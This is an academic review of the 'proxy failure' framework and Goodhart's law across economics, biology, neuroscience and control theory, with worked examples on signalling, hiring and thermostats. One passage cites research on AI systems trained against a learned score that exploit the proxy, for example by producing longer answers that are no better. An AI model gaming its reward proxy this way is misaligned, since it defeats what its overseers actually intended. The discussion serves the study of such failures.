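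Two psychologists, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers, described a related conflict, in which people misunderstand on purpose. A landlord asks a tenant to do some weeding, and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. A child told to put a tablet down places it on the table and keeps watching. Neither is maximising a score, and both know what the other person meant. Adding caveats to the request won't help much, since each one creates a new loophole, but an appeal to shared understanding ("you know what I mean") might. The same appeal would have no effect on a machine optimising a numerical objective. Fernández-Dols mentions an experiment in which people misreported coin flips for money when the rules seemed arbitrary, but not when the rules were clear and fair.

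Mihnea Moldoveanu, who teaches management at the University of Toronto, instead emphasizes the agents' knowledge. Suppose a salesperson earns a quarterly commission of 10% on the first million dollars of sales, 15% on the second and 20% on anything above that. Four million dollars of sales spread evenly over the year earn $400,000 in commission. If the salesperson closes all the deals in a single quarter, the same sales earn $650,000, and the firm's revenue becomes erratic. Moldoveanu argues that agents can nearly always exploit incentives in this way, because firms hire them for knowing more about the task than the regulator does. One remedy is to employ former agents to monitor the current ones.

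An explanation that relies on agents' goals or knowledge cannot be general, because many agents in the framework, such as neural patterns, have neither. Braganza and colleagues wrote in reply to Moldoveanu that agents need no sophistication. They agreed with Burns, and with Ullman and Bridgers, that regulators should look for common ground where it exists, but added that in most non-human cases it makes no sense to speak of an agent's own motivation to serve the regulator's goal.

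That reply preserves the framework's scope but weakens its claim that the cases share a causal structure. By Woodward's standard, cases with a common structure should respond to the same changes. Fair rules and a sense of common purpose reduce gaming among people, but no change to a synapse corresponds to this. Biology has a partial counterpart, since the reproductive interests of a mother and her embryo can overlap to varying degrees, but brain circuits lack even that. The human cases therefore have an additional cause beyond whatever they share with the others.

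### Proxies that were poor from the start

Jakob Kapeller and colleagues, who study the sociology of science, raised a different objection: most proxies overlap only partly with the goals they stand for, so a proxy can do damage without any feedback loop that widens the gap. They compared three cases from academic life and concluded that only one clearly fits the definition of proxy failure.

Evaluation by citations is the case that fits. Some researchers cheat to raise their counts, but a feedback loop also operates without cheating. Large, established fields attract more newcomers than small ones and so collect more citations. Evaluators use citations to judge researchers, departments and journals, which makes the large fields more visible and draws still more people into them.

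Scientific publishers' profits fit the idea of proxy failure less well. Profit is supposed to indicate how well a firm performs, and these firms earn margins of 20 to 40%, well above those in other industries. They do so with large indirect subsidies, monopoly rights over what they publish, and unpaid writing and reviewing by researchers. Profit is therefore a misleading measure of what publishers contribute, even before anybody adapts to it. Feedback could also play a part, if the industry's growing concentration pushes profits up further, but Kapeller and colleagues consider that pattern harder to establish and unnecessary for seeing that the measure is bad.

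Their last case is the public impact of research, which universities measure by counting things like public appearances and citations in policy documents. These counts measure how far a researcher's influence reaches, but not whether it does any good. Eugenicists, for example, had a huge audience in the 1920s. Feedback might make things worse if scientists became careless to get attention, but the measure would be flawed even if they all stayed scrupulous.

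Braganza and colleagues distinguished open from closed failure largely in answer to such cases, and they classed publishers' profits and public impact as open failure because these were poor proxies to begin with. They said they had widened the term, instead of insisting on their original definition, because so many commentators had used it for both kinds. This is a sensible way to run a conversation between disciplines, but it gives Kapeller and colleagues what they asked for, since one name now covers two causal situations.

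The philosopher Konrad Szocik called quotas for women and racial minorities a failed proxy for equality, partly because they benefit a small, unrepresentative group and do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. Braganza and colleagues replied that these complaints imply only open failure and could just as well support wider quotas. Szocik's other worries, that quotas provoke a backlash or create an illusion of success, would be closed failure and would count against relying on them more heavily. Calling quotas a proxy failure is therefore not enough to decide whether to widen them until somebody finds out which of these processes is at work.

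Kapeller and colleagues also suggested checking which examples in the target article's table involve a feedback loop. Braganza and colleagues sorted the commentators' examples this way but not their own two dozen, so it remains unclear how many of the cases that motivated the theory meet its definition.

Drug discovery is harder to classify. Arash Sadri and Sepideh Paknezhad say that for about four decades, researchers have mainly selected candidate drugs by how strongly they bind to a chosen protein, instead of by their effects on a whole organism. Sadri's analysis found that only 9.4% of approved small-molecule drugs came from this method. Sadri and Paknezhad first treat researchers as the regulators and the things they study as the agents. They then admit that the pressure on the proxy is hard to find in this interpretation, and offer another in which the reductionist outlook is the regulator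 and the researchers are the agents.

Braganza and colleagues listed the case under closed failure without choosing between the two readings. The choice matters because a molecule cannot change in response to a screening test, and binding strength is presumably no worse a guide to a drug's effects than it was forty years ago. Any deterioration is therefore in the researchers' choice of what to look at.

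Even in its widened sense, the term "proxy failure" excludes some proposed examples. The ecologist Peter Nonacs suggested that a better example was the rarity of visible marks by which a male bird could recognise his own chicks. Such a mark would be risky, since a male might kill a chick that turned out to be another's. Braganza and colleagues answered that no proxy has failed here, because the signal is missing only because it is advantageous not to send it.

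### Addiction as a problem of timing

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist who has long studied self-control, accepts the usual account of how drugs hijack the brain's reward signal but thinks it is incomplete. The same neural process ranks a drug and a good meal, so the process alone is not enough to identify which of them is a failure. A gap between reward and evolutionary fitness doesn't identify a failure either. Contraception increases people's welfare while reducing their number of offspring, and few would call it an addiction.

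Ainslie distinguishes addictive rewards by their time course. People prefer them only when they are close, not before or afterwards. Ainslie would reserve the word "hijackers" for proxies that produce such temporary preferences, and would define a goal as an objective that persists through them. By this definition, someone whose desire for a drug never wavered would have an unusual goal, which an observer could fault only for its eventual effect on fitness.

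One cause that Ainslie considers is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists have found in both people and animals. In its simplest form, the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay. Suppose a person can have a reward of 50 on a certain day or a reward of 100 three days later. Ten days beforehand, the rewards are worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and 100/14, or about 7.1, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. When the day comes, the smaller reward is worth 50 and the larger only 100/4, or 25, so the person takes the smaller. Someone who discounted at a constant rate per day would never switch. Ainslie's other candidate is appetite, which can make a reward rise sharply in value once it is near and which people tend to leave out of their plans.

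In the example, the person's preference reverses even though the rewards and the rule for valuing them stay the same. No part of the system has learned an easier way to produce the proxy. In the target article's account, by contrast, the drug inflates the dopamine signal itself. Both processes may well operate in the same addict, but they call for different kinds of help. The person in the example would get the larger reward by making a binding choice ten days ahead, and peahens have no obvious equivalent of that solution.

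Ainslie's last point is about proxies that people make up for themselves. A belief can be rewarding whether or not it predicts anything, for example that eating a certain food is morally good or that Matisse painted the picture one has bought. Ainslie compares such beliefs to fiat currencies, which have value without any gold behind them and need protection only from inflation. Standing out from its rivals protects a belief, perhaps because of a rare coincidence or an authority's endorsement. A proxy that makes a good story may become a goal in its own right, and Ainslie says this capacity sets proxies in the mind apart from the other kinds in the target article.

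Braganza and colleagues welcomed this last idea, citing money, which people first wanted for what it could buy and now often pursue for itself. They connected it with the human ability to form goals that did not come from evolution. They did not address the proposal about temporary preferences, which is more troublesome for them because it suggests that their main neural example needs a second explanation. Self-made proxies also raise a difficulty, because once a proxy has replaced the goal, the two no longer differ, and an observer can speak of failure only by holding the person to a goal that the person has given up.

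### Four ways to lose the link

Five years before the target article, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) argued in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the law covers several mechanisms, developing four that Garrabrant had proposed in an online post. *New paper* (2018), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant worked, states that the law is "not a single phenomenon". In Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model, a regulator cannot see the goal and therefore accepts only options that score above some threshold on the proxy.

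| Mechanism | What breaks the link | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | Selection | Choosing basketball players by height |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | Selection | Relying on a wind gauge beyond its design limit |
| Causal | The regulator's own action changes the relationship | Intervention by the regulator | Building so many windmills that they alter the wind |
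| Adversarial | Another party with different goals acts on the proxy | An agent with its own goals | Breeding cobras for a bounty |

Regressional failure is the simplest mechanism, and it can occur without anyone responding to anything. Suppose an employer tests many candidates, and each score is the sum of the candidate's ability (the goal) and luck on the day (the noise). Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate who scores 2 could have an ability of 2 and no luck, or an ability of 1 and luck of 1. The second combination is about 2.7 times as likely, because two moderately unusual values are more common together than one very unusual value paired with an average one. The expected ability of a candidate who scores 2 is 1, because ability accounts for half of the variance in scores.

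A candidate who scores 4 has an expected ability of 2, so the shortfall grows with the score. The employer should still hire the highest scorer, who is probably the best candidate, though by a smaller margin than the test suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure, but *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, says it seems the easiest of the four kinds to overcome, by applying Bayes' rule.

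Both are right, because Bayes' rule corrects the estimate without removing the noise. If all the candidates took the same test, the employer halves every score and the ranking stays the same. The correction can change the decision when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate who scores 2 on a test with a noise variance of 3 has an expected ability of 0.5, while one who scores 1.5 on the original test has an expected ability of 0.75.

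This kind of failure can also do harm, depending on the shape of the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model, in which the measure equals the goal plus an independent discrepancy. With bell-shaped noise, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls towards zero as the regulator becomes more selective, but extremely slowly. The correlation can turn negative if extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal. Beyond a certain point, a very high score is then more likely to reflect a large discrepancy than a high value of the goal, and selecting still higher scores makes the result worse. In this case, even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 can become counterproductive once the regulator selects fewer than about the top 14%. A regulator can therefore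 damage the goal by pursuing a good proxy, even when nothing is responding to the incentive.

The different mechanisms also call for different remedies. David Haig, Dakota McCoy's co-author on the 2020 paper, observed in a commentary that people may work better when they do not know how others will judge them, because clear criteria are easy to game. But secrecy does not remove luck, so the employer's top scorers would disappoint just as much if they had never heard of the test. Secrecy would not help a peahen either, because mutations arise without any information about her preferences, and some produce impressive displays using few resources.

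Other researchers have drawn the boundaries between the four mechanisms differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against a learned score, treats causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. For example, long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good, so a system that selects for length gets longer answers that are no better. The study treats adversarial failure separately, as active manipulation of the score, and its results might not hold in that case. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, an online post, groups regressional and extremal failure together as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid.

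### Do passive options count as agents?

John and colleagues address the classification in an appendix, where they divide its four types into two groups. They call regressional and extremal failure *inferential*, because a procedure searches a fixed set of possibilities and selects ones for which the proxy is a poor guide. They call causal and adversarial failure *control* problems, because somebody acts on the world and changes the proxy, the goal or both. To cover both groups with one account, they extend "agent" to passive things, such as options or strategies that a regulator selects for their high scores.

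Joining causal and adversarial failure is the easier step to defend. Manheim and Garrabrant say that adversaries work by way of the other mechanisms, so "adversarial" describes who broke the link and "causal" describes how. A teacher who alters grades and a pupil who copies answers both raise a score without adding any learning. However, John and colleagues justify the step by saying that the two "simply differ in the mechanism by which the proxy is optimized", which sits oddly with their defence of a single mechanism. The difference also matters because a proxy treadmill needs an opponent that keeps searching for new methods. A pupil whose method of cheating stops working will look for another, but the wind does not look for a way around the windmills.

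The step from inference to control is more doubtful. John and colleagues consider inference without action to be of minor interest, and argue that the failure becomes causal as soon as somebody acts on the faulty inference. Their example is a robot whose actions make the measure worse. The employer also acts on the scores and is disappointed, but the proxy has not deteriorated. Hiring the top scorers changes nobody's ability, and next year's test will be exactly as informative as this year's. The scores are a poor guide to who is better among the people hired only because the employer has removed everyone else from the comparison. In the terms John and colleagues introduced a year later, this looks like open failure, but they did not return to the appendix when they drew that distinction.

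A small change to the example strengthens their argument. Suppose that the candidates are organisms that copy themselves, and that only those scoring about 2 reproduce. Their average ability is 1 and their average luck is 1. If offspring inherit ability but draw their luck afresh, their average ability and average score are both 1, and the proxy is as good as it was. Now suppose that the second component is instead an ornament that takes little energy to grow and that offspring also inherit. The next generation then has an average ability of 1 and an average score of 2. The proxy now overstates the goal across the whole population, and the gap will widen as long as new variation keeps appearing. No organism has tried to do anything in either version, and the two differ only in whether offspring inherit the discrepancy.

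Treating passive things as agents is reasonable where feedback alters what they, or their successors, produce next. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this in a footnote, citing evolution, in which each generation arises from the states selected in the one before. The main examples in the target article all meet this condition. Sons inherit plumage, strengthened synapses make the same action more likely, and Hanoi residents kept producing rat tails for as long as they were paid for them. A drug screen does not meet it, and neither does a single round of hiring, unless later candidates hear about the test and start to practise. The hiring example also shows an ambiguity in the word "selection" beyond the one Bartlett found, since the word can mean either picking from a fixed set or changing what the set will contain.

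## The case that older general theories already cover it

Burns, Kapeller and others complained that the framework joins too much under one name, but Tuomas Pernu, of the University of Eastern Finland, thought it was not general enough. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, called the analysis "maybe even revolutionary" but noted that John and colleagues describe proxy failure in words taken from human affairs, such as "goal" and "agent", even though they want to show that it needs no intentions. Pernu looked for more basic concepts in control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how one system can hold another in a desired state.

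### Two controllers and one signal

The usual example of feedback control is a room thermostat. Someone sets it to 20°C, a sensor measures the air, and the device turns the heating on when the reading falls slightly below 20 and off when it rises slightly above. It needs no information about the weather or the heat leaking through the walls. A reader commenting on the online post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) pointed out that a boiler twice as powerful would make no difference to the thermostat's performance, except in extreme cold. In adaptive control, a more elaborate kind used when conditions are uncertain or changing, the controller also adjusts its own settings. It originated in the design of controls for supersonic flight.

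Pernu describes proxy failure with a controller, a target, and a signal that carries information about the target to the controller. The target changes its own state in response to the controller, so two adaptive systems act on each other. An inaccurate signal alone is not proxy failure. For example, a lamp next to a thermostat's sensor makes the reading too high, but the lamp does not adapt in ways that increase the error.

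Suppose a landlord who wants a smaller heating bill locks the thermostat at 20°C, and a tenant who prefers 24°C discovers that a damp cloth over the sensor lowers the reading. If the cloth lowers it by b degrees, the thermostat heats the room to 20 + b, so the tenant adjusts the cloth until b is 4. The thermostat and the tenant are both controllers, and each now has its own variable at its target, with the reading at 20°C and the room at 24°C. For the landlord, this is a proxy failure.

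Pernu thinks we can tell which of two systems controls the other only from the viewpoint of a larger system that includes both. We say that a drug controls an addict because we take the view of the whole person, who has long-term goals. Even from that view, there might be no failure in the case of a "willing addict". Pernu concludes that all organisms and evolutionary processes form hierarchies of control systems, and that proxy failure can appear at any level. The comparison between evolution and a control system goes back at least to 1858, when Alfred Russel Wallace likened natural selection to the centrifugal governor, a device that slows a steam engine when it runs too fast.

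Braganza and colleagues welcomed the suggestion and replied that they had been trying to describe nested hierarchies of control. But they argued that the wider system does not always have the more relevant goal. When a company profits from its customers' addictions, for example, the company is the wider system, but few people would judge the outcome by its profits. They also doubted that Pernu had eliminated human vocabulary, since a controller's "target state" is another term for a goal.

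The second reply seems right. The thermostat's 20°C is what the landlord wants. Pernu also admits that adaptive control has no single coherent definition, and that "adaptive" means different things in different fields. In engineering, an adaptive controller has a fixed set of parameters whose values vary with conditions. In biology, an adaptation is a trait that has spread because it gave its bearers an advantage. So control theory can describe the thermostat and the tenant exactly, but the general theory that would also cover peacocks is still a proposal.

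### What a good regulator must contain

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove a famous general claim in control theory, that regulating a system requires modelling it. They thought this would give neurology a theoretical basis, because a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently would have to contain a model of its surroundings.

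In their mathematical setting, an outcome Z depends on the state of the system S and the regulator's response R. They call regulation successful when the entropy of Z is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the outcome is always the same. The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome z₁ and sometimes one that leads to z₂. It could lower the entropy by always choosing whichever outcome is already more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces a single outcome for each state.
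2. If two responses in some state lead to the same outcome, switching between them at random adds complexity for no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has exactly one response to each state.

Such a regulator's response is a function of the state, R = h(S), and this is all that "model" means in the theorem. For example, a heater that adds 25 degrees when it is −5°C outside, 15 degrees at 5°C and 5 degrees at 15°C keeps the room at 20°C, and one could work out the outside temperature from the heater's setting.

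The main criticism is that this is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that a regulator that merely copied its input to its output would qualify. *A Straightforward Explanation* points out that a regulator that always made the same response would also qualify, although its response would reveal nothing about the system. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also claims too much, because the proof covers only good regulators without unnecessary complexity. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note this in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, and Conant and Ashby concede it in their own comments on the theorem.

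Two other assumptions matter more for proxy failure. The proof assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, whereas John and colleagues trace the need for proxies mainly to regulators' poor observation. It also measures success by low entropy, which isn't the same as a good result. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably heats a house to 350°F, which would score very well. The tenant's room, steady at 24°C, would score as well as the room the landlord wanted. One reader of Wentworth's post replied, fairly, that the two authors never claimed that low entropy meant a desirable outcome. But this means that the theorem can't serve as an account of proxy failure, because it leaves out both the imperfect measure and the possibility of hitting the wrong target.

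An ordinary thermostat may not fall under the theorem, since it senses the temperature it controls and has no direct information about the weather. Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation error-controlled and illustrate it with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain generates heat, but this is only a reserve mechanism. In a stream of icy air, nerves in the skin detect the cold first, and the cow's temperature rises without falling beforehand. Conant and Ashby consider error control inferior because an error has to happen before the regulator can respond. Many regulators in the proxy framework cannot even correct errors this way. A peahen has already mated by the time her offspring show their quality, so she has to choose a mate by some earlier sign.

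Researchers have since proved better theorems. Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator does have to store a model. Information must arrive in two rounds, storing the first round must carry a penalty, and the second round must determine which of many different problems the regulator faces. The regulator then has to keep everything from the first round that could be relevant to any of those problems, and the least it can keep amounts to its best estimate of the system's state.

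Virgo and colleagues took a different approach, in which an observer specifies a "good set" of states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if some collection of joint states of agent and environment lies inside the good set and the combined system never leaves that collection once in it. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having and updating beliefs about its environment, although the beliefs may be trivial.

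The observer chooses the good set, but the system's behaviour is physical and anyone can check it. In the landlord's building, the states with a reading of 20 and a room at 24°C lie inside the tenant's good set and outside the landlord's, so the two could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the heating works. Braganza and colleagues accept that proxy failure is relative to an observer in the same way. Virgo and colleagues add that once someone has written the good set down, there is a definite answer to whether the system stays in it. A theory of proxy failure could use this to fix the goal in advance.

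### A pressure without an opponent

Arash Sadri and Sepideh Paknezhad, who asked in their commentary on drug discovery whether the agents were molecules or researchers, also wanted a more general theory, for a different reason. They think the framework fits target-based drug discovery, which selects molecules by binding strength. They trace this method to an earlier practice, rational drug discovery, in which binding was one source of information among several and researchers made the final choice by watching a substance's effects on whole organisms or tissues. The pioneers of that approach included the Nobel laureates Paul Ehrlich, Gertrude Elion, George Hitchings and James Black. Binding strength gradually gained priority until it replaced the observations it had once supplemented. Sadri and Paknezhad add that the few approved drugs from the newer method often work through mechanisms unrelated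 to their intended target.

Sadri and Paknezhad see the same habit in neuroscientists, who want to understand behaviour but spend their effort on neurons and circuits, and something similar in molecular biologists and medical researchers. But they have trouble applying the framework's central idea to these cases, the pressure that makes a proxy a worse approximation of its goal, because neurons gain or lose nothing from how researchers study them. They locate the pressure in scientists' reductionist outlook and in technology that keeps making smaller parts easier to examine, and they say that covering these cases may require a more general account of proxy failure.

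The reply from Braganza and colleagues contains a candidate, *proxy pruning*, which they took up from the commentary by Higgins and colleagues. In proxy pruning, people drop the parts of a measure that are hard to read or communicate until only a simple measure remains. Target-based discovery fits this well, because a binding strength is a single number that is easy to compare and report. Pruning acts on whoever chooses the measure and does not need an agent that learns to produce the proxy, whereas proposition B concerns feedback on those whom the measure rewards. A theory that included both would be more general, but it would have two sources of pressure that need different remedies. Someone worried about pruning would insist on keeping the awkward observations, which would do little to stop a typist from tapping one key.

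### Selection as a general theory

The claim that one process operates in evolution, learning and culture is much older than the target article. Skinner argued in 1981 that selection by consequences replaces explanations modelled on classical mechanics in all three. Darden and Cain (1989), in *Selection Type Theories*, extracted an abstract pattern from natural selection and applied it to the immune system and to theories of how the brain works. The fullest attempt, *A General Account of Selection* (2001), was also a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, published with commentaries. In it, the philosopher David Hull, the immunologist Rodney Langman and the behaviour analyst Sigrid Glenn compared biological evolution, the immune response and operant conditioning, looking for an account that covered all three without becoming "so general as to be vacuous".

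Their solution was to require three linked elements. Something must make copies of itself (*replication*), the copies must differ (*variation*), and how they fare in their surroundings (*environmental interaction*) must affect which of them copy themselves next. The immune system literally meets these conditions. The body contains many immune cells with different receptors. A cell whose receptor fits an invading microbe multiplies, and its descendants vary slightly and compete again. In learning, an animal's responses vary and reinforcement makes some of them recur.

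Many of the objections concerned learning. Heschl (2001), in *Natural selection and metaphors of "selection"*, restricted natural selection to living organisms that spread or disappear through differences in reproduction. On this view, learning reorganises an animal that already exists, and calling it selection is a metaphor. Another commentary objected that the account of learning left out stimuli, although the general definition of selection emphasised interaction with the environment. *Operant Learning and Selectionism* defended the comparison by separating what is essential to selection from what is peculiar to each case. Organisms replicate across space, so parent and offspring can exist side by side, while responses replicate across time, one after another. The commentary treated this difference as irrelevant to the model. Whether it is irrelevant is the same kind of question as whether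 the differences between a synapse and a rat farm matter to proxy failure, and neither side's definition of selection settled it.

Simon and Hessen, in *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, repeat a warning that Glenn and a colleague made in 1994. Saying that an animal's behaviour changed because it learned, the warning goes, is somewhat like saying that species changed because of evolution. People already said that before Darwin, whose achievement was to identify the processes responsible. "Proxy failure" could likewise name a problem without explaining it if it were offered as the reason a measure went wrong.

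General selection theory already covers the part of the target article that rests on Skinner. It is stricter in requiring replication, which excludes a drug screen and a single round of hiring. John and colleagues cannot exclude these on that ground, since they count passive options as agents.

Selection theory can explain why plumage spreads or why a habit strengthens, but it has no concept of a goal, and so no term for a gap between what spreads and what someone or something was selecting for. John and colleagues add that term and claim that the gap tends to widen. This addition is useful when a goal exists independently of the selection, as the Hanoi officials' goal did. When the selection itself is the only evidence of a goal, selection theorists may reasonably feel they don't need the extra description.

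### Signalling, where two fields share an equation

Signalling theory is the best example of what a unification across economics and biology can achieve. The economist Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), asked how employers could recognise able applicants when they cannot observe ability and every applicant has a reason to claim it. Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi asked why females should trust a male's display. His answer, the *handicap principle*, was that a burdensome tail is convincing because a male of poor quality could not survive carrying one.

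The core of both arguments fits in two inequalities. Suppose that senders are either good or bad, and that a receiver treats as good anyone whose signal reaches a level s. Being treated as good brings a benefit B. Each unit of signal costs a good sender c₁ and a bad sender c₂. Nobody gains by stopping short of s or going beyond it, so each sender chooses between s and nothing. The signal separates the two types if good senders find it worth sending and bad senders don't:

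c₁s ≤ B and c₂s ≥ B

Dividing by the costs gives B/c₂ ≤ s ≤ B/c₁. If c₂ is greater than c₁, a range of signal levels works. If the two costs are equal, the range is a single level at which everyone is indifferent, so the signal doesn't reliably separate good senders from bad ones. If bad senders have lower costs than good ones, no level works.

Suppose employers pay an extra $100,000 over a career to workers they believe to be able, and a year of education costs an able worker $20,000 in fees and effort and a less able one $50,000. Any requirement between two and five years then separates them, because only the able worker gains by meeting it. Three years, for example, would cost the able worker $60,000 and the less able worker $150,000. This works even if education teaches nothing useful, as Spence's basic model assumes.

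The same argument applies to peafowl, with different units. B is the extra offspring a male fathers when females choose him, and the costs are the offspring he loses because a longer tail shortens his life. Alan Grafen's *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (1990) extended the argument to males of every level of quality. In the model's stable outcome, better males advertise more and females judge their quality correctly, provided that additional advertising is more costly for worse males. The paper persuaded many of the mathematical biologists who had doubted Zahavi's idea to accept it.

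This unification does well on the tests set out at the start. In both fields, the relative cost of the signal is the variable that matters, and changing it has the same effect. Job applicants and peacocks do not need to be alike in any other way. The theory also rules out some outcomes. A researcher can in principle measure what a signal costs each type of sender, then use the inequalities to predict whether the signal is honest before finding out.

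Even so, biologists disagree about what Grafen showed. In *The Handicap Principle: how an erroneous hypothesis became a scientific principle* (2020), Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued that Grafen's model did not vindicate Zahavi, who held that signals are honest because they are wasteful. Grafen's result depends on costs that differ with the signaller's quality, not on waste. Penn and Számadó conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. In their view, honest signals evolve because they are an efficient investment for those who send them.

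The algebra supports them on the main point. If c₁ is zero, so that the signal costs good senders nothing, any level above B/c₂ still separates the types. The signal stays honest because cheating would be costly for a bad sender, and in equilibrium nobody cheats, so nobody bears that cost. An enormous tail that burdens all males equally reveals nothing if they also benefit from it equally. Costs need not differ if the benefits do. If B₁ and B₂ are what good and bad senders stand to gain, separation requires only that B₁/c₁ exceed B₂/c₂. Biologists misread the shared equation for years, but critics could use it to show exactly where the reading went wrong.

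### What the proxy framework adds to signalling

John and colleagues discuss signalling at length, and another commentator, Harris, mapped signalling models onto their framework in more detail. The proxy treadmill already follows from the inequalities above. Suppose that less able workers find an easier way to complete a year of education, perhaps by choosing undemanding courses, so that c₂ falls from $50,000 to $30,000. Three years now cost them $90,000, which is less than the $100,000 they gain, so the old requirement no longer separates them from able workers. Employers can restore the separation by asking for four years, which would cost less able workers $120,000. Able workers must then study for a fourth year too, and their net gain falls from $40,000 to $20,000. If c₂ falls to $20,000, no requirement separates the two groups and employers need a new signal. These two responses are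 the escalation and elaboration that John and colleagues describe.

Spence's and Grafen's models take the costs as given. John and colleagues' main addition to this older theory is their argument about feedback and complexity, which gives a reason why c₂ should fall over time. This claim is more testable than most of the framework because it predicts the direction in which a parameter moves. But it needs a further premise, because good senders may also find less costly ways to signal. If c₁ and c₂ fall in the same proportion, the level required rises and the signal stays as informative as before.

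Some signals also survive although cheating is easy. Nonacs gives the example of poisonous prey, which warn predators with bright colours that many harmless species copy. The colours may then be a very inaccurate guide, yet predators still respect them. Suppose that eating a harmless animal is worth g to a predator, that attacking a poisonous one loses it L, and that a fraction p of the brightly coloured animals is poisonous. Attacking is worthwhile only if (1 − p)g is greater than pL. If a poisonous meal does nine times as much harm as a harmless one does good, the predator should avoid all brightly coloured animals as long as more than a tenth are poisonous. Nonacs concludes that the success of a proxy in ecology depends on the consequences of mistakes and on who bears them. Braganza and colleagues suggested classing mimicry as *proxy exploitation*, in which an outside party uses a signal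 that others have established. The term fits, but it doesn't explain why the signal lasts, as the calculation does.

Braganza and colleagues wrote that principal–agent theory in economics, signalling theory in ecology and research on AI alignment had each developed a literature that seemed to address proxy failure. This made them wonder whether earlier scholars had been wise to avoid a general theory, but they decided that barriers between disciplines could also explain the lack of one. Their own team, which included a neuroscientist, an economist and an ecologist, met almost weekly for more than three years before becoming confident that they were talking about the same things.

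That is a good reason to want a common vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence that the vocabulary explains something the separate literatures do not. Economists and biologists can compare Spence's argument with Grafen's without such meetings, because Spence and Grafen both state what varies and what follows when it does. To do the same, John and colleagues would have to say when bad senders' costs fall faster than good senders' costs, and they have no estimate of either rate for schools, peafowl or any of their other cases.

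## Whether evolution has goals

Unlike signalling theory, whose inequalities need only benefits and costs, proxy failure requires a goal, because a proxy fails only by drifting away from the goal it stands for. In the case of the Hanoi rat bounty, a historian can look for the goal in what the officials wrote. There are no such records for peahens, and John and colleagues grant that a peahen may act as if to maximise her offspring's fitness without representing that goal in any way. They also write that, at the top level of life, natural selection regulates all living creatures by how well they pass on their genetic material, and they call passing it on the goal. The biological half of the framework therefore makes one claim about animals and another about evolution itself, and the claim about animals is much easier to defend.

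### Purposes without a mind

Biologists often write as if nature had purposes, as when they say that a heart is for pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, most accounts since Darwin have tried to give this language a natural basis, whereas many nineteenth-century writers gave it a theological one. Such language still makes biologists uneasy. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed several reasons, including that it seems to attribute minds to things that lack them and to explain present traits by their future results.

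In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word *teleonomy*. *Goal attributions in biology* explains that the term was meant to distinguish an objective and scientifically important kind of goal-directedness from discredited ideas, such as the idea that evolution follows a plan. That idea had once been a serious competitor to natural selection. In a later essay, *Idea of Teleology*, Mayr recounts that after Darwin many biologists accepted that species change but disliked natural selection so much that they preferred any other mechanism. One was orthogenesis, the theory that an inner tendency pushes lineages in a fixed direction.

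Mayr took up Pittendrigh's word "teleonomic" in a 1961 article in *Science*. Woodford credits the article with a now widely recognised approach to purposive language. Mayr held that a migrating bird acts purposefully because it carries a genetic programme for migrating, and that a historical process such as evolution cannot act purposefully. Other biologists adopted the term and defined it in their own ways.

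John and colleagues use *teleonomy* more loosely than Mayr did. In an appendix on terminology, they write that teleonomy "or the 'intentional stance'" justifies treating systems as if they had goals, because doing so is useful and efficient even if nothing represents those goals. They add that this holds whatever goals really are. The *intentional stance* is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by assuming it is a rational agent and working out how an agent with its beliefs and desires would act. A mother rat that kills a malformed pup behaves as though she knew it would not survive and did not want to waste milk on it. That description can be a good guide to why the behaviour evolved even if the rat never has such a thought.

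The appendix treats teleonomy and the intentional stance as interchangeable, but they are justified differently. Mayr's teleonomy was a claim about what an organism contains, and it could be false. The intentional stance is a tool, justified only where it predicts well. A theorist who relies on that justification has to show separately that each goal is useful for prediction. The stance's success with rats and peahens doesn't show that it's useful to attribute a goal to evolution.

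### Organisms, genes and selection

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha examines this kind of language, which he calls *agential thinking*. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, biologists treat the products of natural selection as agents, as when they say that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores away. In the second, they treat selection itself as an agent trying to achieve something. Okasha thinks the first form is generally well grounded but the second often causes confusion.

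On Okasha's account, an organism is agent-like if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's own fitness. Most organisms come close to meeting this condition. Wilson objects that few can meet it strictly, since nearly all contain some genes that spread at the expense of the rest, and suggests that unity comes in degrees, as it does in people.

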